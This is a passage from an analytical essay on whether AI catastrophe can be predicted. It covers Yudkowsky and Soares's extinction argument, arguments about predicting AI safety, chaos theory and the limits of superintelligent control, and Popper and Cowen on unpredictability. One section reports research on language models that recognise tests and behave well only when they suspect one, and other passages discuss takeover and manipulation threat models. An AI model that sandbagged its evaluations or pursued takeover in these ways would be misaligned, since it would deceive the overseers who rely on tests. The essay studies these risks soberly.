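In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, applied this reasoning to human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review by Lincoln Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their division of predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". Nobody can predict which lottery numbers will come up, but it is an easy call that your ticket will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but it is easy to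 predict that the ice will melt.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that humanity would end if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, but hard to predict which goals it would have or which weapons it would use. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers train an AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals into it, so it may pick up strange goals. In the same way, evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and people ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and would win any conflict with them.

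The middle of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that the story is not a prediction. Each turn in the plot may be plausible, but a few of them together make the whole story very unlikely. (If a story has ten turns and each is 70% likely given the ones before, the chance that they all happen is about 3%.) Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outcome is easier to predict than the story because many different stories lead to the same outcome.

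They do not claim to be certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on the website, they compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might still save him. But they say extinction is overwhelmingly more likely. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

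### What the chess forecast has that the extinction forecast lacks

We can predict that a chess program will win largely because we know its goal. Deep Blue's programmers chose that goal, and the rules of chess define winning. Yudkowsky also knew where his friend was driving. He and Soares say that nobody will know a superintelligence's goals, so they have to argue that almost any goal it might have would lead to disaster.

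Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose we don't know. If we saw that it gathered and distributed energy efficiently, we could still recognise it as the work of an intelligent designer, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. Very different goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps, an idea known as instrumental convergence. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI with ambitious goals to seek resources, but it doesn't show how much the AI would take, or whether some concern for people would hold it back.

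The comparison with melting ice suggests more certainty than this argument can provide. Physicists can work out that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the molecules leave the ice intact, and they have good reason to think those arrangements are no more likely than the others. Nobody knows how to count an AI's possible goals in this way. Even if most of them were deadly, developers train the system towards what they want rather than picking a goal at random. Kraus makes a related objection to the comparison with evolution, which had no engineers to pause it and test how it was going. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that training selects for good performance, not good motives. They may be right, but this claim about training is disputed, and it doesn't follow from the number of possible goals.

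The chess forecast also rests on a long record of games. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov said that he doesn't think the top players take on machines any more, because "you know the outcome". Chess organisations use past results to calculate Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. That is about 0.09 at a gap of 400 points and about 0.01 at 800.

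No one can calculate ratings for humanity and a superintelligence, because the two have never competed. Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to conflicts between human societies with unequal technology, such as the Aztecs facing Spanish guns. This again raises the problem of choosing a reference class, because both sides in those wars were human.

We also don't know how often easy calls turn out to be right. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and found, among others, the prediction that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, which someone could have made in 1975. The book also mentions a failure: anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, would die when her plane was destroyed in 1972, but she survived. One failure proves little, but authors cannot use examples they chose after the fact to show that they are well calibrated. To test their calibration,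 someone would have to write down many easy calls in advance and count how many came true.

Skill also doesn't decide a game by itself. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes winning nine of ten games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which started each game without its queen. Kraus similarly argues that intelligence is not the same as power. A superintelligence would start with few resources of its own, and people could make its position worse by guarding their biology laboratories or by having other AI systems monitor what it writes.

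However, intelligence may be a bigger advantage in the real world than in chess. Stockfish is limited to a known set of legal moves and can't invent a new piece, but nobody knows everything that is possible in the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that we didn't know was possible. They add that it could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself within minutes. Kraus grants that this could greatly speed up its research but doubts that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

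There is a fair case that a superintelligence would probably win if it set out to defeat humanity. The many ways it could win strengthen that case, but they are not evidence about whether it would try. If it had a 50% chance of trying and a 99% chance of winning if it tried, the chance of disaster by this route would be 49.5%. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would refuse to serve the people who built it.

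Experience with weaker systems might supply some of the missing record. Developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and check how well this works. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone provide little evidence about one that could, much as a spacecraft that works on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus answers that their argument depends on a sudden jump in ability between the two AIs, which is far from certain. If abilities grow gradually, evidence from one generation should apply better to the next.

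### Does knowing an AI's goals help?

DeepMind did not need to predict the moves of its Go program AlphaGo to know that it would play to win. Developers might similarly hope that they won't need to predict an AI's actions if they make sure it has good goals. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this reasoning fallacious. They agree that nobody has to predict every action, but they think that finding out what goals an AI has already involves predicting what it will do.

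Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on what a goal is. If an AI's goal is only a summary of how it behaves, as "rabbits want carrots" means that rabbits tend to eat them, then we can't know that an AI doesn't want to hurt people until we know that it doesn't tend to hurt them. If the goal is something that the AI learned in training, we may be wrong about what it learned. They imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze. Out in the world with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to like red floors. The remaining possibility is that engineers write the goal directly into the machine. They accept that this would solve the problem, but they see no sign that anyone will be able to do it for a general AI.

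The example of the robot is convincing, but the charge of circularity is overstated. Inferring a goal from past behaviour and using it to predict future behaviour is ordinary induction. Someone who has watched a rabbit eat carrots all week has learned something about what it will eat next week. Such inferences go wrong mainly when circumstances change, as they did for the robot, so the difficulty is one of degree. We may also become able to find an AI's goals by examining its internal workings instead of its behaviour. Kraus reports progress on this but describes today's chatbots as "fundamentally opaque".

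### Can a machine predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no one can have a reliable method for predicting whether a highly intelligent AI will be safe. Their argument is meant to apply to each intelligent system separately, whereas the halting problem rules out a single method for all programs. The argument concerns deliberation, by which they mean weighing reasons to reach a decision or belief.

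1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a method for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that makes harmful behaviour more or less likely.
3. Therefore there is no such method.

They do not derive the first premise from anything more basic, but they find it intuitively plausible because the only way to find out which option the reasons support is to weigh them. They say the premise is compatible with determinism. A scientist who knew the full state of your brain might predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but you could not save time by using this method on yourself, because it would take far more computation than deciding. They also say the premise is not specific to human psychology,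 since any intelligent being would have to weigh reasons.

The second premise depends on two further claims. One is that a safety method has to be simpler than the AI it applies to. The other is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could use any method sufficiently simpler than itself.

Developers could try to build an AI that cannot run the prediction method, for instance by denying it access to its own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, because they have no idea how to make a system that can learn almost anything but not this. They also consider a method more complex than the AI, but they worry that it would itself be a general intelligence that needs checking, and they think a complex but unintelligent method is pure speculation. Yet running a copy of the AI in a sealed test environment is a prediction method no simpler than the AI itself. The copy would need careful containment,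 but developers would not have to check an endless series of new and cleverer systems.

Another difficulty for the argument is that a method could guarantee safe behaviour without predicting any deliberation. Melo and colleagues proposed an output judge that would do this. Such a judge is hard to write, but the argument is about a different problem.

The argument's weakest point is the word "certainty" in its first premise. Developers do not normally need to be certain that a system is safe, and would be glad to know that it is very unlikely to do harm. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this objection and concede most of it. The argument would rule out probabilistic predictions only if no intelligent system could predict its own decisions even with high probability. They find this implausible because people predict their own decisions all the time. Someone can be fairly sure, without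 thinking it through, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They conclude that the argument counts against provably safe AI but not against probabilistic predictions of safety.

They still doubt that probabilities will be good enough. With so much at stake, they want any estimate to have a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent. They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI and perhaps as dangerous.

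This reading overstates what a controller needs. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator has to respond to the state of the system, but it may treat many different states alike. A thermostat keeps a room warm by detecting whether the air is below a set temperature, without modelling every draught. The theorem doesn't settle whether an AI's dangerous states are as easy to detect as a cold room, and they may well not be.

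Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because they think the behaviour of systems more intelligent than us lies beyond an "epistemic event horizon". But they also say their argument makes a catastrophe more likely. More accurately, it removes one source of reassurance, the hope of a proof of safety. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on how such systems behave, and we can't learn that from an argument about what we can prove.

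### Models that suspect a test

The demand for a margin of error is easier to meet than Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. If a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often it misbehaves by testing it on cases drawn at random from real use, even if they can't predict when it will misbehave.

That condition may not hold. Some language models write that they suspect they are being tested, and the experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues suggests that a model able to recognise a test can look safer than it is.

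Tests could reveal much less about a model if it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such scenarios. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it was suspicious in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. From those 40 runs, the testers can rule out only a failure rate above about 7% with the same confidence.

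The real situation may be better than this, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not act differently. The tests also remain a fair sample if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use. But the situation may also be worse, because a model might suspect a test and not say so.

A model's ability to recognise tests limits prediction in practice, but not in principle. The model does not have to be smarter than its testers to do this, just as a pupil can recognise an exam without being smarter than the teacher. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building scenarios from records of real use, although a more capable model may notice smaller differences between the two.

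## What does chaos theory rule out?

A model that recognises tests is hard for its developers to predict, but a better-informed forecaster might succeed. Chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow very fast, limits what any forecaster can predict, including a superintelligence. In debates about AI, people have used it mainly to dispute warnings of catastrophe. They argue that if even a superintelligence cannot foresee much, it may be less dangerous than the warnings suggest.

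### Small errors that grow

*The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes chaos as motion that never settles down or repeats, in a system whose past fully determines its future and where a very small change at the start makes a large difference later. Researchers call this last property sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern interest in it to a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who had found that a weather simulation gave quite different results when he restarted it from rounded figures.

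Sensitivity to starting conditions does not by itself make a system unpredictable. If the money in a bank account doubles every ten years, a $1 error in the opening balance doubles too, but it remains the same fraction of the total, so the forecast gets no worse. In a chaotic system, the error grows while the quantities stay within limits, so it eventually becomes as large as the whole range of possible values.

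The Lyapunov time, τ, measures how quickly this happens. It is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*). An initial error ε grows to about ε*e*^(*t*/τ) after a time *t*, so if we can tolerate an error of Δ, our forecast is useful for a time

*T* = τ ln(Δ/ε).

The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so measuring the starting point ten times more precisely adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, however precise the measurement was before.

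The Lyapunov time is about a millisecond for chaotic electrical circuits, perhaps a few days for the weather, and four to five million years for the inner solar system, according to the encyclopedia article *chaos theory* on doc.surf. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, part of an investigation by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) put the practical limit for weather simulations at about ten days. Beyond that, the simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

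### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how long anyone could predict a ball bouncing between three round discs, to show that such limits would also apply to a superintelligence. He simplified the game by leaving out friction, the slope of the table and the bumpers that kick the ball. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two discs is at least 5 cm.

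1. Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disc by a distance *b*. It strikes the disc at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. A small error d*b* in the path therefore changes the angle by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ), which is at least d*b*/*R*.
2. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ.
3. The ball travels at least a distance *L* to the next disc, so by then the error in its position is at least 2*L*dθ, or (2*L*/*R*)d*b*.

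With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Suppose we know the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 m. After eight bounces the error is about 0.04 mm. After twelve it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

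Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than twelve bounces because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring its position more precisely than an atom's width makes its speed less certain. This overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation gives a quantum limit nearer 10^-17 m, which would allow about 22 bounces. But the correction supports Heninger's main point, since ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

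### What a superintelligence could not foresee

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this reasoning to a kind of story people sometimes tell about powerful AI. In its version, an AI locked in a box says something that makes you use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan "ridiculous", because somewhere along the chain an event will depend on something no intelligence could predict.

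The human brain might be one such thing. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which single neurons, small networks of neurons and sense organs behave chaotically under some conditions and regularly under others. For example, when researchers flash a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, it responds the same way to every flash. At higher rates its response repeats only every two flashes, then every four, and above 15 flashes a second the response becomes chaotic.

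The evidence for whole brains is less clear. Recordings of electrical activity during epileptic seizures show chaos in which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or just noisy. AI Impacts argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, an AI could not rehearse a long conversation with a simulated copy of someone to find the perfect words to manipulate them.

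Persuading people doesn't require simulating their neurons. A fraudster who sends the same letter to a million people needs only some of them to reply, and doesn't need to know which. AI Impacts accepts that people are sometimes predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because the chaos has stable statistics. It suggests that the upper limit on persuasion may be fairly low, but says it hasn't made the obvious check of how well people can brainwash one another.

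Heninger and Johnson also point out that in simple chaotic systems, we can often predict how frequently different things will happen even when we cannot predict what will happen next, much as we can predict climate better than weather. In other systems, the frequencies change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Even then, some patterns may remain predictable, and a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

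A post by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) goes further than AI Impacts did, taking Heninger and Johnson's argument to imply that warnings like Yudkowsky's may misdescribe the risk from superintelligence. AI Impacts wrote that the story about the tone of voice is not crucial to many people's views, and presented its list of affected arguments as a starting point for discussion. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not rely on predicting a long chain of events exactly, since a superintelligence with many ways to win could switch to another if one failed.

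Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence is more useful for short-term goals than for long-term ones, where detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence included Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence still gives some advantage where there is chaos.

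### Controlling without predicting

Heninger's most criticized claim was that if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. The writer Gwern Branwen and others replied that people often control things they cannot predict far ahead. For example, someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by seeing which way it is leaning now and moving the hand.

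Heninger had already described how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They mostly keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Heninger took this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since players have to avoid it. Branwen thought it showed that the limit on prediction hardly restricts the score. A player who cared only about the score could also cheat, for instance by steering the ball with a magnet.

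Some critics added that if chaos prevented any agent from achieving ambitious goals, it would have prevented humans from achieving theirs. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable in the world.

Heninger's own figures show how much feedback helps. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position only to within 0.1 mm, a million times an atom's width. Without corrections, it loses track of the ball within four bounces. If it can correct the ball's path before every bounce, the error grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disc, but each correction brings it back to 0.1 mm, so the machine can keep the ball between the discs indefinitely.

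Scientists argued about this long before the debate over AI. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that computers would let people control the weather. A famous summary of his view is "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the words are the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of a talk von Neumann gave around 1950. Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong, because a small push to a chaotic system would only turn one chaotic motion into another.

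In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that does what von Neumann had hoped for, at least in simple systems. A chaotic system keeps passing close to motions that would repeat forever if undisturbed, but are as unstable as a pencil balanced on its point. The method is to wait until the system comes near one of these motions, then hold it there with small nudges.

Dubé and Després demonstrated this with a simple equation in which each value of *x* determines the next one:

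*x*(next) = *r* *x*(1 − *x*).

At *r* = 3.8 the values are chaotic. If *x* were exactly 1 − 1/3.8, about 0.737, it would stay there, but any small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step. A deviation of 0.0001 would reach about 0.1 in twelve steps. The controller can cancel the 0.0001 deviation by raising *r* by about 0.0009 for a single step. Dubé and Després held the system at this value of *x* for 2,000 steps, then stabilized cycles of two, four, five and seven steps. They never changed *r* by more than 0.1% or needed to predict more than one cycle ahead.

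Engineers may be able to prevent extreme events in a chaotic system without removing the chaos. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (2019) describes a controller that switches on shortly before an extreme event, prevents it, and then switches off, leaving the rest of the turbulence alone. The method does not yet work for extreme events confined to a small part of the flow.

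Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried a similar approach on a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their program made a one-hour forecast, worked out where removing water vapour just above the sea would weaken the storm most, and removed it there. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all but the one that restricted the interventions to the smallest areas. In some successful runs, the area treated at any one time was below 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study found that cooling the ocean would require treating about 100,000.

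Nobody can do this to a real storm yet. The program received very dense and accurate measurements, and its forecasts used the same equations as the simulated storm. The interventions would have required cutting evaporation by a quarter to a half, in places that changed from hour to hour. But the experiment is good evidence that forecasting one hour ahead, and updating the forecast every hour, can be enough to influence a chaotic system over several days.

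AI Impacts points out that controlling a chaotic system requires correcting errors faster than they grow and being able to act on whatever is causing them. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, complete control of a person would require precise interventions inside their head more than once a second. Partial control could require far less. For example, an employer can get someone to turn up for work without controlling their thoughts.

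These limits affect some takeover plans much more than others. An AI that loses contact after sending one message would need a plan that survives every later surprise, but one that can keep watching, sending messages and changing its plans doesn't need to foresee those surprises. This is a reason to restrict an AI's continuing access to the world, though chaos itself doesn't limit that access. People can also respond to what the AI does, so the result may depend on which side notices and reacts faster.

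### When long-range forecasts are worth having

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) found in *Prediction* that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when the distant future is very uncertain and changing course is expensive.

In their model, a decision-maker such as a firm repeatedly adjusts a quantity *X* to follow a changing target θ. In each period it loses ½(*X* − θ)² for missing the target and ½α(*X* − *X*(previous))² for changing course, where α sets how costly changes are. The second cost rises with the square of the change, so one large change costs more than several small ones that add up to it. Moving *X* by ten units at once costs 50α, but moving it one unit at a time over ten periods costs 5α. Early warning therefore saves money, which ought to favour long-range forecasts.

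In the 2018 draft of their paper, Millner and Heyen then ask how the decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy between the near and distant future. In the main example, most of it goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little to anything more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment is very costly. This is because the decision-maker receives new forecasts every period. An event now ten periods away will later be one period away, and an accurate forecast then can make up for earlier mistakes.

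The result depends on the decision-maker being able to adjust. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts this with a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. Millner and Heyen also assume that overshooting the target is as bad as undershooting it, and that the decision-maker's actions don't affect the environment. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world deciding how much to reduce its emissions.

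For AI, the need for long-range forecasts therefore depends largely on whether mistakes can be reversed. A school deciding how to use chatbots can change its rules every year, so it hardly needs a forecast for 2050. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a superintelligence is more like planting the crop, except that there would be no next season. Short-range forecasts could still help people decide whether to build one, but couldn't help them recover afterward.

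### Is history chaotic?

Some writers apply chaos theory to society as a whole. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Brian Klaas complains that many models of the social world are neither right nor useful, and recommends learning to navigate its chaos instead of searching for regular patterns. A system in which small causes sometimes have large effects, as small accidents seem to have had in history, may not be chaotic in the mathematical sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chaotic system must also be deterministic and nonlinear (roughly, its responses are not simply proportional to their causes).

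Among groups of people, AI Impacts found some of its clearest evidence of chaos in traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically. It is more sceptical of studies that report chaos in financial markets, because markets have so many variables that chaos is hard to tell from noise, and traders who find a pattern tend to make it disappear. It leaves open whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

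The usual ways of detecting chaos are hard to apply to history. If scientists know a system's equations, they can calculate how fast errors grow. If they don't, they can start the system many times from nearly the same state and see whether the results diverge. Historians don't have equations for history and can't rerun it. Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) notes that even in physics, nobody can be completely certain that a system is chaotic rather than misunderstood.

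A record of failed forecasts would not settle the question either, because forecasts of a random process also get worse the further ahead they reach. How quickly the errors grow could help distinguish chaos from randomness. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. In a random walk, where each step is independent of the last, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so it is only ten times larger after 100 steps than after one. To detect this difference, researchers would need many precise forecasts of the same quantity, over a period when the underlying process did not change. Researchers cannot agree whether normal brain recordings show chaos or noise, and they have far less data on technological history.

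People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently within about a decade of each other. If history were sensitive to every small accident, we would expect societies with different pasts to develop in very different ways. These cases are therefore some indirect evidence that certain developments don't depend much on the details, although their timing and consequences still might.

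People also work to make society more predictable. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow compares this to nudging a pinball machine to influence the ball (quoted in Quotable Math, 2021). Traffic engineers, for example, design roads to keep cars flowing smoothly, and governments build flood defences. Such efforts can fail, but when they work they reduce the effect of small disturbances.

History is still hard to predict. New technologies change which quantities matter, so a complete description of society in 1900 would not have included the number of computers. In this respect, history could be harder to predict than a simple chaotic system, whose rules stay the same.

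A proof that history is chaotic would not show how far ahead people can predict it. The inner solar system is chaotic, but astronomers can predict eclipses centuries in advance because its Lyapunov time is millions of years. Anyone who argues from chaos that AI's effects are unpredictable in principle needs an estimate of the Lyapunov time for those particular effects and a reason to think nobody could correct course along the way.

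## If no one can foresee the effects of AI, is that a reason to carry on?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought history was unpredictable because discoveries change its course, and people can't know in advance what they will discover. Writers who distrust warnings about AI often rely on this argument, and Tyler Cowen alluded to it when he urged readers to "take the plunge".

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to foretell humanity's future, as Karl Marx foretold the fall of capitalism. Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasts about AI, quotes Popper's summary of the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. It has five steps:

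1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Historicism therefore fails.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who had predicted the exact content of Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1900 would have discovered it in 1900. Popper also gave a formal proof about a human or machine that tries to predict its own future results, and credited Alan Turing with the technique.

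*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected the population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Marx's forecast had a further problem, because publishing it added to human knowledge. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses of their system and fix them. Predictions of an AI disaster could prove false in the same way if people heed them and prevent it.

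Popper immediately limited his conclusion. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it.

Because of this limit, Popper's argument doesn't refute the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that humanity would end if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Their prediction is conditional, and the phrase "anything like current techniques" restricts it to roughly current knowledge. However, Popper wanted conditional predictions to come from testable theories, and nobody can test this prediction on a superintelligence in advance.

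### Popper's argument in debates about AI

The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch calls a statement about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. He thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism, because people can foresee problems but not the ideas that will solve them. In 1900, for example, people had no conception of nuclear power. But they had no conception of nuclear weapons either. New knowledge creates problems as well as solving them, so our ignorance of it could make us too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic.

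Masrani uses Popper against longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future. Many longtermists give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. One of them, Max Daniel, had argued that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100 but not different in kind. Masrani replied that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop. If a child is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two, it would be a mistake to expect a height of fifty feet at fifty. Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.)

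Laws do differ from trends, but that difference doesn't separate what we can predict from what we can't. Climate forecasts for 2100 also depend on how much fuel people will burn, which no physical law determines. Pension funds plan decades ahead using trends in life expectancy. Masrani accepts that people may extrapolate trends, though not arbitrarily far, and we can't use Popper's argument to work out how far a particular trend will continue.

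Ben Chugg, who has criticised longtermism alongside Masrani, was asked on the Effective Altruism Forum about using forecasters' track records to decide whose predictions to trust. Chugg preferred to evaluate the arguments directly. This is reasonable when readers can check every step of an argument, but Popper's followers doubt that anyone can do so for arguments about the distant future. If they are right, a forecaster's track record is one of the few independent tests available.

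### Forecasting progress without foreseeing discoveries

People can often predict when they will learn something, or how much they will learn, without knowing what they will find. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its leaders planned to finish in 15 years. The project took 13, although nobody knew beforehand what the sequence would be.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects can work similarly. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't, without either side having to say what AI will invent. At these stakes, the bet is good for MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth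 is above 20%.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes the same kind of forecast about AI's abilities. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reasons that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He reminds Pinker, a psychologist sceptical of AI catastrophe, that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, a sum GPT-4 could do easily. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Alexander's blog, notes that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

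Such forecasts are compatible with Popper's argument, but they don't settle whether AI will be dangerous. That may depend on whether researchers discover how to control a superintelligence before someone builds one. A forecast that AI will become more capable doesn't show which will happen first.

Popper's argument has some force here, but it applies to optimistic predictions as much as to pessimistic ones. If nobody can know what researchers will discover, nobody can be confident that they will fail to make AI safe, or that they will succeed in time.

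### Why Cowen would take the plunge

Cowen used unpredictability to argue for going ahead. In his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country was dominant and technology did not change radically. He expected AI to bring radical change, and thought war might end American dominance. Because people aren't used to such upheavals, he regarded most of their responses to AI, optimistic and pessimistic alike, as ways of coping.

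Cowen's main comparison was with the printing press, whose effects nobody had foreseen. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggested that it played a part in the Wars of Religion. He thought that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press, and that people had also been right to go ahead with fire, although it can kill.

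Thoughtful people talk themselves into fearing AI, in Cowen's view, because destroying is easier than creating, which also makes it easier to describe how the world might end than how all the parts of a good future might fit together. The longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, he thought, the more pessimistic they become and the more they fall for "an illusion of predictability".

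This may describe how some people came to their views, but it doesn't show that the views are wrong. If destruction is easier than creation, that is also a reason to think destruction is more likely. A working society depends on many things going right, and there may be many ways to break it.

Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that the old stability is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. He argued that if people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do, they should at least get something in return. He expected AI to bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks, and prolong American dominance. He thought that if Americans waited, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He still supported alignment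 work and had funded some of it.

Cowen's reply to the objection is incomplete. If a city is no longer safe, its residents have a reason to leave, but not to take the first plane they see. They might do better to wait for a mechanic to inspect it, or to go by road. Similarly, even if the world is about to change whatever we do, some ways of developing AI may be much safer than others. Cowen's argument that a slower approach would be worse relies on predictions about China and the failure of diplomacy.

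### What Cowen has predicted since

Cowen has since made many predictions about AI. Two months after the post, he held that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk, according to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In February 2026, on The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that the smartest AI systems were very Western and this was arguably the biggest "soft power win" in history. According to the summary of his March 2026 column in The Free Press, a government might be tempted to put brakes on AI, but America's enemies would not.

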